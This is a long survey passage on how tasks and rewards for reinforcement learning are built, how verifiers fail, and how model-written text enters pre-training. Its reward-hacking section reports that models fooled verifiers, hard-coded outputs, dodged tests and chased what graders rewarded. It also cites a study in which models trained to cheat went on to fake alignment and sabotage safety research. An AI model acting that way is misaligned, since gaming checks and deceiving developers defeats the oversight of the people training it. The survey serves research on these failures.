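*Golden Goose* turns text that has no checkable answer into multiple-choice questions. A language model, here GPT-5, removes an important stretch of reasoning from the text and writes false alternatives of similar style and length. The model in training receives the text with the gap and the options in random order, and the verifier only checks whether it chose the removed passage.

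One example begins with a textbook question about why ammonia turns a copper sulphate solution dark blue. The answer is an explanation with several chemical equations, so a simple program could not mark it. GPT-5 removes the first equation, and the task is to pick it from a list where the other reactions are plausible but wrong.

Lu and colleagues also had ProRL's model write the missing passage, but it failed every attempt on more than 83% of the mathematics tasks, largely because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from scratch. When the model chose from three options instead, most tasks were too easy because it could eliminate the wrong ones. With nine options, it solved more than 70% of the tasks on some attempts but not all, which is the mix of results that GRPO needs.

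The paper's main dataset of more than 700,000 tasks comes from the three collections described above, in which other researchers had already paired questions with answers, even though the paper's title refers to "unverifiable internet text". Only a separate set of about 180,000 cybersecurity tasks starts from raw web pages, mostly from FineWeb, a filtered web crawl. These pages were so messy that GPT-5 first had to extract or summarize a useful passage. GPT-5 may therefore have written some of the text in these tasks, as well as the false options.

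The new tasks restarted the stalled training. Over 1,100 more GPU-hours, ProRL's model gained 3.48 points in science with them and 0.13 without them. In mathematics the gains were 2.71 and 0.63 points, and in programming 2.12 and 0.95. The comparison shows that fresh tasks help more than tasks the model has stopped learning from, but it is weaker evidence about the multiple-choice format. RLVE, a set of hand-designed problem generators that also supplies fresh tasks, worked very well for mathematics but added only 0.62 points in science.

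In cybersecurity, 100 training steps raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on three benchmarks from 74.6% to 79.0%. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, which rose by ten points, while the other two rose by 2.3 and 0.7 points.

### Tasks written or altered by a model

A model can also write the whole task. *Synthetic Data RL* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2025) required only a description of the task and its input and output formats from the user. GPT-4o turned the description into keywords, and a search program used them to find relevant passages in a library such as Wikipedia. GPT-4o then wrote questions based on the passages. For the answer key, it answered each question several times and kept the most common answer.

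GPT-4o then adapted the questions to Qwen2.5-7B, the model in training, by writing harder versions of those the model solved and easier versions of those it failed. The final training set had 500 questions, with priority for those the model solved only occasionally. Training with GRPO raised the model's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, by 29.2 points to 91.7%. This nearly matched the score from reinforcement learning on the full human-written training set of 7,473 problems. Adding 100 human examples to the 500 questions raised the score by only 0.4 points.

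The 500 generated questions don't necessarily hold as much information as the 7,473 human-written ones, because the base model already had much of the ability and GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the questions and the answer key. A majority vote can also produce a wrong answer.

Other methods start from existing problems and keep altering them during training. *DéjàQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) started with templates based on GSM8K and had the model being trained rewrite them. In one of its problems, a fog bank covers 9 miles of a city every 256 minutes. The question is how long it takes to cover all 72 miles, and the answer is 2,048 minutes.

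One kind of rewrite moves the fog to a scientific experiment but keeps the numbers, and another adds an irrelevant sentence about fog creeping over rooftops. Neither changes the answer. A third kind changes the mathematics by having the fog start at 64 miles per 256 minutes and slow uniformly to half that speed by the far side. The model then has to work out a new answer, and it gave 384 minutes, which is correct if the speed falls steadily over time. The answer is about 399 minutes if the speed falls steadily with distance, which the wording also allows.

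*DéjàQ* keeps problems according to their learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the problem. This value is highest when p is one half and zero when p is 0 or 1. A problem with a wrong answer key usually gets a low value too, because the model's answers rarely match the key. To stop errors from accumulating, the program periodically replaces some altered problems with original ones. Röpke and colleagues found that combining rewriting and selection in this way worked better than ordinary reinforcement learning or selection alone.

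Models can also generate the software environment for a task. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a fully synthetic pipeline that produced 1,000 environments based on everyday situations, with an average of 35 tools each.

### A model that sets its own tasks

Synthetic Data RL needs a stronger model and DéjàQ needs seed problems. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) needs neither. It trains one model to write tasks as the proposer and attempt them as the solver. A code executor, a program that runs Python, does the checking.

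Each task consists of a program, an input and an output. Suppose the proposer writes a program that reverses a list and chooses the input [1, 2, 3]. The executor runs it and gets [3, 2, 1]. Hiding one of the three parts gives the solver something to find:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and looks for an input that would produce it. Any input that works is correct.
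- In induction, it sees a short description and half of a set of inputs and outputs, and writes a program that must also handle the other half.

The executor runs each proposed program to get the correct output, so the proposer never has to state it. The executor also rejects programs that crash, use certain risky system packages or give different outputs on two runs. Finally, it checks the solver's answer.

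The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The proposer's reward is zero if the solver always or never succeeds, and otherwise 1 minus the solver's success rate. A task solved in one of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.875, and one solved in seven of eight earns 0.125. This favours the hardest tasks that the solver can still sometimes solve, whereas DéjàQ's formula favours tasks it solves half the time.

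Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program that returns its input unchanged, though they note that the model could have started without it. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder on mathematics and programming tests from 40.2% to 50.4%. The best competing model trained on human-written tasks scored 48.6%.

However, that rival started from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B, not the version specialized in code. Trained on tasks it set itself, the ordinary model averaged about 47%, slightly below the rival, which was trained on 57,000 curated tasks. On Llama 3.1 8B, human-written tasks also did slightly better, at 20.5% against 19.2%. The "zero data" in the paper's title also doesn't count the pre-training data, the existing text and code from which the base model learned to read and write programs.

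### Environments made to order

Code executors work well for short programs, but AI companies also want models that can file an expense report or find figures in a financial database. Few public datasets cover such work, so the companies commission environments. Barber and Denain describe this market in a post for an Epoch AI newsletter, using answers from 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers.

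One example of an environment is a copy of Airbnb's website with invented listings. The model receives the page in a structured form and can click or type. A task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat in a city on certain dates, and a grader checks the final answer. Other environments copy Excel, Slack or a Bloomberg terminal. One copy of an application may support hundreds of tasks, while a software-repair environment often has only one task.

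Engineers build the application, but writing good tasks takes knowledge of the work. An expert writes the request and a way of grading the result, and the supplier tries the task on models. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. If no attempt succeeds, a second expert may show that the task is possible by solving it without seeing the answer. The grading method usually needs many revisions before models stop finding ways to cheat.

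The suppliers include specialized start-ups and older data-labelling companies such as Mercor, Surge and Turing. In Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's speaker calls the company "the primary agentic data vendor to the leading labs". Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* advertises 2,500 enterprise tasks that the company built with NVIDIA to train Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. AI companies also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. They can also pay for exclusive use of a supplier's environment, which two founders say costs four to five times the ordinary price.

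Tasks sold as expert-written may have been written by someone else, so an invoice is poor evidence of who wrote them. Z Finance's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on China's data trade, describes an order for 100,000 questions and answers in law, medicine and programming. The buyer paid 50 yuan for each, but after several subcontractors had taken their share, students did the work for between 1.5 and 3 yuan. Buyers usually inspect only 3% to 5% of a delivery, so some contractors prepare the first 5% carefully and generate the rest with a script. The article takes the story from another Chinese outlet and names neither buyer nor seller. The order was also for simple questions and answers, not full environments.

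### Records of use

People who use an AI product create potential tasks as they work. When a programmer asks an AI editor to fix a bug, the request could become the prompt, the project's files the starting point, and the project's tests the verifier. Barber and Denain mention that Cursor, which makes such an editor, can build training tasks from user data. Prime Intellect sells a similar cycle to other businesses, which train a model, deploy it, and use the records of its work in the next round of training.

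There is little evidence about how often this happens. According to Z Finance, a single record of real user behaviour may cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan, and a full record of complex work across several tools about 10,000 yuan. Z Finance also reports that an unnamed AI company once made all its employees record their screens to help improve its model. Neither account shows whether the records became checkable tasks or examples for a model to imitate. Either way, the records are private and may reveal a lot about the people who produced them.

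### Open collections

Outsiders can examine some large collections in detail. *Golden Goose*'s main dataset is among the largest by number of tasks, but each is a single multiple-choice question. Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, published in July 2026, collects about 365,000 tasks that require a model to use software, drawn from 23 existing sets. About 198,000 involve software engineering, 137,600 involve searching for information and 28,600 involve the command line.

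SWE-smith, the largest component, contributes 83,519 tasks and now covers eight programming languages. Another set has nearly 60,000 questions about biomedical papers. Terminal-Lego contributes about 13,800 command-line tasks, which a model wrote from questions on the programming site Stack Overflow.

The total overstates what is ready for training. It includes several benchmarks, such as SWE-bench Verified, and many tasks that do not work. Prime Intellect tested some of the software sets by checking that each task passed with the known fix and failed without any changes. R2E-Gym lost only 56 of its 4,578 tasks, but Multi-SWE fell from 4,703 to 2,232. SWE-rebench-V2 fell from 32,079 to 6,275, partly because the company dropped whole programming languages whose images were broken. The total still counts all 32,079. Prime Intellect published the rejected tasks alongside the cleaned sets, so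 anyone can check its decisions.

### A public repository inside a private environment

Suppose a company builds a task from an open-source calendar program on GitHub. The code, an issue about a time-zone error and the pull request that fixed it are all public. The company copies the version from just before the fix and packages it in an image. It rewrites the issue as a request from a manager, adds a simulated chat system and task tracker, and has a model write extra tests. It then keeps the image on its own servers or sells it to one customer.

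Almost all the code in this environment is public, but the task is not. *SWE-Universe* describes a similar process on a large scale. Alibaba's agents turned public pull requests into images and stored them in the company's cloud registry, each with a checking script that averages 28 lines. Chen and colleagues published an account of their method, but they note that other companies have built between about ten thousand and a hundred thousand such tasks without disclosing the technical details. An outsider can read the original repositories, but can't tell from them which version a model started with, what request it received or which changes earned a reward.

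## How answers are checked, and what goes wrong

In pre-training, each document supplies the correct next token. In RLVR, the verifier's score serves as a label, marking each rollout as an example to follow or avoid. A wrong score is therefore an error in the training data, even when the task and its stored answer are sound.

A false positive, or false pass, is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. A false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) treats false passes as the greater danger because they lead more directly to cheating. The common kinds of check tend to make different mistakes.

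| Check | Example of an attempt | Score | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a final answer | "0.5", when the stored answer is 1/2 | 1 if the checker does the arithmetic, 0 if it compares characters | Rejects correct answers in unexpected forms |
| Running tests | A function to find the largest number in a list, which wrongly starts from zero | 1 if every test list has a positive number | Accepts wrong programs |
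| Proof checker | A valid proof that every number above 5 and below 3 is prime | 1, although no such number exists | Accepts proofs of badly translated problems |
| Rubric applied by a model | Advice on chest pain that earns 3 of 4 points | 0.75 | Credits points that the answer has not earned |
| Majority vote | "9", when five of eight attempts gave 9 | 1 | Rewards a common error |
| Model's own confidence | An answer the model considers 80% likely | 0.8 | Rewards a confident error |

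Lean, the best-known proof checker, uses a small core program to check every step of a proof. An accepted proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of five Lean benchmarks by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman. The audit produced 4,833 findings, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some formal statements were trivially true, and others were impossible to prove.

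### Correct answers that checkers reject

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used rule-based checkers on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected an average of 14% of correct answers, and 22% on a harder set of problems. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, so the problem may get worse as a model improves.

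In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that another checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, were correct, and a manual review of 200 of these found only one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer, followed by differences in formatting and notation. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it isn't comparable with Huang and colleagues' 14%, which is a share of correct answers.

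These rejections make some tasks useless for training. Early in one training run, the checker rejected every attempt at 50% of the tasks, while the language models rejected every attempt at only 35%. So for 15% of the tasks, the model made at least one correct attempt but learned nothing.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct answers without changing their meaning. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two of them were the same library with different settings, and they disagreed on half of the cases. With the library's default settings, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and just adding a full stop after the answer could make the checker reject it. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for actual training.

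Xin also found that one checker accepts some wrong answers because it treats two numbers as equal if they differ by no more than 0.01%. It correctly rejects 1,001 when the answer is 1,000, but accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000.

Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck only the answers that the rules rejected. This raised average accuracy after training by 2.3 points and made training take 25.7% longer.

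### Wrong programs that tests accept

Tests can catch errors only on the inputs they cover. MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, has about three tests per problem, while an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same 250 problems, rewarding some with the original tests and the others with the extra ones.

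The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups of models differed by only 0.20 points on new problems. Zhang inspected all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. About 48% were clearly wrong, and most of the others reflected problems with the tests. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, and their share did not grow over 400 steps of training. This suggests that weak tests may do little harm in a short run with a small model, but Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

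Software-repair tasks leave more room for error. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write patches that would pass a task's tests without fixing the reported problem. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a patch that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix for 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The figure for the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 was 57.8%. These rates come from deliberate attacks, and some of the differences may be harmless. Sonnet 5.5 wrote a passing patch that differed from the correct fix on an input described in the bug report for only 21.8% of the tasks.

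Rajan then examined the solutions that SWE-smith's developers had used to train their larger model, all of which had passed the tests. Rajan ran the 873 that were not identical to the correct fix, and 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case in the bug report. A language model reviewed these differences and classified 6.9% of the 873 as wrong fixes. Two other model reviews put the range at 6.4% to 10.5%, but no person labelled the cases. One patch checked for the random seeds that the tests used and returned answers from a prepared table.

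Adding tests can create the opposite error, where correct answers are rejected. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the bad patches, 61.9% of the new tests also rejected the correct fix.

### How a false pass changes the update

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task. Two programs are correct and six are wrong, but weak tests accept one of the wrong ones. GRPO then gives these advantages:

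| Program | With accurate tests | With weak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct program | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| The wrong program that passes | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| Each of the other wrong programs | −0.58 | −0.77 |

Because of the false pass, training strongly reinforces the wrong program instead of slightly penalising it. It also reinforces the correct programs less.

The effect is stronger if none of the eight programs is correct. Accurate tests would fail all eight, and the task would have no effect on training. If one wrong program passes, its advantage is +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. False passes therefore influence training most on tasks the model can't yet solve.

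Random errors are less serious. Suppose a verifier randomly rejects 14% of correct answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. Correct answers then score 0.86 on average and wrong ones 0.10. The gap between them is 0.76 instead of 1, so the model learns more slowly but in the right direction. In general, the gap is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If J is zero, the score contains no information about correctness, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers.

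Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, even though J was still positive, so tolerance for wrong rewards also depends on the model.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much worse. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing a particular word. When the word was "python", final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the checker accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy reached only 64.3%. A loophole that worked only half the time had no such effect. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can find and repeat an error matters more than how often the error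 occurs. But 44 of the 46 training studies in their survey used a Qwen model, and most tasks were mathematical.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns the score without doing the task. It is older than RLVR. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the course.

Language models can also exploit a verifier in simpler ways. Huang and colleagues trained a model to judge mathematical answers and used it as the verifier while training another model. After about 450 steps, the training reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o's independent assessment of the answers fell. The model being trained had begun to output a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, which Gupta and Joshi also cite, reports an experiment in which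 94% of a model's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

In programming, a model may make its code exit before the tests run, so the test software records no failure. It may also copy the expected outputs into the program, or rewrite the tests if it has access to them.

A model can also act on what it infers the grader rewards, even when there is no loophole. 钟 (2026), in *你的AI在干活还是在刷分*, describes an OpenAI study from July 2026 in which a model was asked for a random odd number and answered 4. According to leftover data in the environment, the grader rewarded even numbers. OpenAI calls this behavior "reward-seeking".

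To measure how strongly a model follows a grader's supposed preferences, OpenAI trained two copies of the model on documents that made opposite claims about which harmless coding styles the grader preferred. It then compared the copies' outputs. OpenAI ran this test on successive versions of a model from a single reinforcement-learning run, before any safety training, and the difference between the copies grew as training went on. The difference stayed near zero when the documents contrasted users with developers and did not mention a grader. In another test, whether late versions kept a promise not to use a restricted tool depended heavily on what they thought the grader rewarded. A good score on an honesty test may therefore partly reflect a model's guess that the test rewards honesty.

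Developers have made some progress against open cheating. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

### Effects on other behaviour

In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told models about possible cheats, then trained them in real coding environments from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. The models learned to cheat, and their behaviour also got worse in situations unrelated to the coding tasks. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misconduct "emergent misalignment".

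Preventing the cheating and using varied safety training both worked. When the model still cheated, the most reliable way to stop bad behavior from spreading beyond the cheating was inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that presents cheating as acceptable. One explanation is that models associate cheating with bad character, and the instruction weakens that association for the training task. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) write in *Conditional misalignment* that Anthropic has used the method in production training.

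Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) used open models at the UK AI Security Institute. The models cheated consistently but became misaligned only in some cases, and inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit. Golechha and colleagues later agreed that low rates of misalignment and wide margins of error made this result hard to interpret.

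In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both the spread from cheating to misalignment and its remedy, inoculation prompts. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so a correct program could not pass. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 on a combined measure of misalignment. With inoculation prompts, the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

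Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model with about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. The model's answers then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. But after the model learned to cheat, its misalignment scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than without the documents. A model's statements about a practice are therefore a poor guide to how training on that practice will change it.

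It is also unclear how well models behave once developers remove the prompts. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models cheated almost every time with an inoculation prompt and almost never without it. But Dubiński and colleagues found that models that had learned bad behaviour by imitation behaved well on standard tests, yet could misbehave again when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it meant the opposite. The effect was weaker but still present when models learned from their own outputs or from examples with reasoning, which is closer to RLVR.

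### Rubrics and model judges

Many useful tasks have no single answer to match and no program to test. For these, developers often write a rubric, which lists what a good response should contain and gives each item a weight. A language model scores the response on each item, and the weighted total becomes the reward. For the chest-pain question, a rubric might give three points for telling the patient to call an ambulance and one for asking about other symptoms.

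Breaking a judgement into parts can help. Viswanathan and colleagues found that training with a judge that used a checklist produced better models than training with specialized reward models, although the judge was less accurate on a standard test of judges. The quality of the rubric matters too. According to Gupta and Joshi, models scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a medical test, when trained with rubrics based on reference answers, and 32.0 when the rubrics were written without them.

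Judges tend to give too much credit. Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge with a panel of leading models. On science rubrics, the weak judge credited 19.8% of the items that the panel rejected and rejected 4.4% of those that the panel credited. When a weak judge graded medical answers, the share of newly credited items that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training.

A strong judge showed no such trend. But when other judges compared answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A better judge can apply a rubric more accurately, but it can't make up for qualities the rubric leaves out.

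Using a model as a judge also lets that model's training data influence what the trained model learns. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks attempts first by verified correctness and then by the score of a model that judges the reasoning. If all eight attempts at a task are correct, the trained model would learn nothing from them under ordinary GRPO, but G3PO spaces their advantages evenly from +2 to −2 according to the judge's ranking. The judge alone determines this update, which makes half of the correct attempts less likely.

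Pronesti and colleagues note that developers generally train such judges on human preferences, and the judge they used for medicine also draws on clinical guidelines. Neither would appear in a list of the new model's tasks and rollouts. The judge's influence can be useful, since the method raised average accuracy on medical questions to 65.2%, from 62.7% under GRPO.

Huang and colleagues' comparison of judges shows this influence more directly. They trained one model with an ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter judge and another with the same judge after extra training in checking answers. The extra training made the judge more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but certain misleading openings fooled it more often, up from 22% of the time to 35%. The model trained with the ordinary judge reached an average of 57.3% on mathematics tests, while the other peaked at 55.6% and then collapsed. Both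 models had the same tasks, so the difference came from the judge.

Some judges are harder to fool than others. A judge that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning showed no sign of being hacked in the same kind of training.

### Rewards without an outside check

Some methods have no outside verifier. In majority voting, the model answers a question several times and the program treats the most common answer as correct. Suppose the right answer is 9 and eight attempts give 3, 3, 5, 7, 8, 2, 1 and 9. The most common answer is 3, so the two attempts that gave it score 1 and the correct attempt scores 0. The other five attempts are wrong and score 0, as they should.

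So five of the eight scores are right, although the chosen answer is wrong. Zuo and colleagues found the same pattern at the start of training, when only 37% of the majority answers were correct but 92% of the rewards were. Their method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the 2024 AIME from 12.9% to 40.2%. But a high share of correct rewards can be misleading, because both attempts that training reinforces in the example are wrong.

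Majority-vote rewards can become less accurate as training continues. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, which Gupta and Joshi cite, describes a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. On large training sets, every reward of this kind that the study tested eventually led to collapse.

Other methods reward the model's confidence. In *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate how much each answer would change the model's parameters if the model trained on it. They favour answers that would cause little change, because these fit what the model already tends to write. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 69.8% on mathematics tests when trained this way, 67.1% when trained using stored answers and 66.5% when trained using an earlier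 confidence reward.

The reward needs careful design, because without a correction for length, answers grew much longer and accuracy collapsed. A smaller model's score on a broad knowledge test also fell from 36.9% to 32.7%, while training with stored answers raised it to 38.2%. Wen and colleagues tested only Qwen2.5 models, and a mathematics model from that family has also improved when trained with random rewards.

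Conditional Expectation Reward (CER) keeps the stored answer but has no separate program or model to compare it with the attempt. Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, use the model's own probabilities instead:

R(a) = Σ P(a | sⱼ) · P(a* | sⱼ) / Σ P(a | sⱼ)

Here a is the submitted answer, a* is the stored answer, and each sⱼ is one of the model's worked solutions to the question. The reward is high if the solutions that would lead to the submitted answer would also lead to the stored one.

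Take the question "Is quantum physics deterministic?", with the stored answer "No". Suppose the model has written two solutions, which give these probabilities:

| Final answer | After solution 1 | After solution 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| "Quantum physics is not deterministic" | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| "Yes" | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

An exact-match checker would reject the full sentence, but CER gives it about the same reward as "No". Xiao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics. CER had the highest average score of any single method they tested, and in mathematics it performed about as well as rule-based checking.

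Partial credit is less suitable when an answer is either right or wrong. In one example where the correct answer is 14, CER gave 14 a reward of 0.752, 13 a reward of 0.313, and 94 almost nothing, although 13 and 94 are equally wrong. The reward also depends on how likely the model already is to produce the stored answer. Averaged over the model's answers, the reward equals the probability that the model will give the stored answer exactly. If that probability is close to zero, even a correct paraphrase will usually earn very little.

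A small amount of outside checking can make self-generated rewards much more reliable. *JURY-RL*, another method in Gupta and Joshi's survey, chooses an answer by a vote among the model's outputs but rewards it only if Lean can verify a proof of it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 over nine tests, compared with 35.56 when trained with the correct answers. In another experiment, obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when researchers selected those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

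## Model-written text in pre-training

Models now also write part of the pre-training corpus. Before training begins, developers have them rephrase web pages, write textbook-like material, and produce worked reasoning, much of it for the last part of pre-training. The new model learns from this text as it would from any other document.

### Rephrasing a web page

A rephrasing pipeline selects pages from a web crawl and prompts a model, often a small one, to rewrite each page, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. It then discards outputs that are far too short or too long and mixes the rest with ordinary web text.

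*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) includes an example web page from an online shop selling an intercooler for a Porsche engine. The language model Mistral 7B rewrote the page in two styles.

| Original page | Rewritten as an article | Rewritten as questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Menu text, and the product name three times | Menu text removed | Menu text removed |
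| 100% more cooling area than the standard part | Kept | Garbled: gives this as the cooling area of the standard part |
| 35% more cooling area than any other replacement | Kept | Kept |
| "Bolts in stock location" | Kept, in a full sentence | Misread: asks where "the bolts" go |
| Twelve model years, listed one by one | Shortened to a range | Kept as a list |
| No general recommendation | Adds that the part is "an ideal choice" | Adds nine questions |

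Almost all the facts in the rewrites come from the page, but the wording, format, praise and mistakes are new. A filter that checks only length would not catch the wrong answer about the standard part.

One page can yield several rewrites. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), the average rewrite has 708 tokens and the average original 1,243, so two rewrites contain more text, on average, than their source. A model can also learn more from different rewrites than from repeated readings of the same text. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, tested this for its model Kimi K2 in 2025. After ten passes over the original text, a model correctly answered about 24% of the questions on a test of factual recall, compared with about 29% after reading ten different rewrites once each.

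The chip company NVIDIA has rephrased far more text for its Nemotron models. It had previously rephrased only the best pages in its web corpus, but for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) it used five prompts to rephrase the next-best tier, from 110 Common Crawl snapshots spanning 2013 to 2025. This produced 2.1 trillion tokens, 1.5 times as many as in LLaMA's entire training mixture. NVIDIA also had a model rewrite its Python code, translate that code into C++, and translate web pages from nine languages into English.

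Automatic quality filters did not work well on the translated pages. After training began, NVIDIA found that the filters gave high scores to some uninformative advertisements and everyday conversations. A further check by a language model removed about 10.6% of the tokens from the version NVIDIA released.

### Writing textbooks from topics and passages

In the second method, the model supplies much of the content. Microsoft used this method for phi-1.5, a small model from 2023. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), the company chose 20,000 topics and generated about 20 billion tokens of textbook-like text on science, daily life and other subjects. It added these to 7 billion tokens from an earlier model's training data. Models had written all of the combined dataset except 6 billion tokens of code.

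Kang and colleagues generated their textbooks in two steps. Mistral 7B read a web page and wrote an outline for a ten-chapter book, aimed at schoolchildren, college students, experts or the general public. It then wrote each chapter, with exercises and answers, from the outline alone, so any facts missing from the outline had to come from the model's training.

Errors can enter at the first step. One outline, based on a page about the Baltimore Orioles' spring training, lists the Gulf Coast League, which was a baseball league, as one of the team's two main training fields.

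Newer pipelines base the generated text more closely on source documents. NVIDIA selected web pages with mathematics at undergraduate level or above and had a model expand each into a textbook section with definitions and examples. The French company Pleias built SYNTH, a corpus of roughly 75 billion tokens, from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles and trained two small models only on that corpus.

### Adding worked reasoning

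Pre-training corpora now also contain questions with long worked answers, a format that developers once kept for post-training. NVIDIA made one such collection for Nemotron 3 Nano in four steps:

1. It filtered a web dataset for advanced, technically sound documents on science, mathematics and engineering, which left about 14 million.
2. It sampled these across topics, so that no field would dominate, and used 4.5 million of them. It cut long documents down to a short excerpt.
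3. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a reasoning model from Alibaba, read each excerpt and wrote a graduate-level question that a reader could answer without it.
4. The same model answered the question without seeing the excerpt, and NVIDIA joined the question, reasoning and answer into one document.

The result was 4.3 million documents with 31.7 billion tokens. NVIDIA describes removing failed questions and the model's verbal quirks, but not checking whether the answers were correct. In RLVR, a verifier would have scored them. (Training on another model's reasoning is a form of distillation, which developers use more widely in post-training.)

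Developers tend to increase the share of such material towards the end of pre-training, when they also reduce the size of each adjustment to the model. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes this for Soofi S, a model that a German consortium trained on about 27 trillion tokens. Reasoning and instruction-style examples already made up 13.9% of the mixture in the first phase and rose to 20.3% in the second, while the share of English web text fell from 50.3% to 36.4%.

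While developing a larger model, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA tested adding synthetic questions and answers late in training. It continued training an existing base model for 100 billion tokens, with and without the added data. The addition raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, from 30.8 to 41.9, and the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, from 64.8 to 66.6. Math scores barely changed. In a similar experiment, questions generated from Wikipedia raised the score on a multiple-choice test of factual recall from 40.2 to 50.2.

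Some of these gains may come from familiarity with the tests. NVIDIA generated the GPQA and MMLU-Pro material from the training portions of many public question sets, but excluded the test portions. Test questions can also easily get into such material. Soofi S's corpus included paraphrased training questions from 25 standard tests, and Droste and colleagues disclose a contamination incident that affected four of the corpus's components.

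### How much of the corpus models write

According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft assigned 40% of Phi-4's training tokens to synthetic text, 15% to rewritten web pages, 15% to filtered web pages, 20% to code and 10% to books, academic papers and similar sources. Models therefore generated 55% of those tokens, plus some of the code.

The shares are different when each document is counted only once. Phi-4's corpus had about 1.3 trillion distinct tokens of filtered web text and about 290 billion each of rewrites and other synthetic text. To reach the planned shares, Microsoft repeated the rewrites about five times and the other synthetic text about fourteen times. Training software can keep such a share constant throughout a run. In the experiments for *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026), it filled each block of training text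 with natural and rewritten examples in a fixed ratio.

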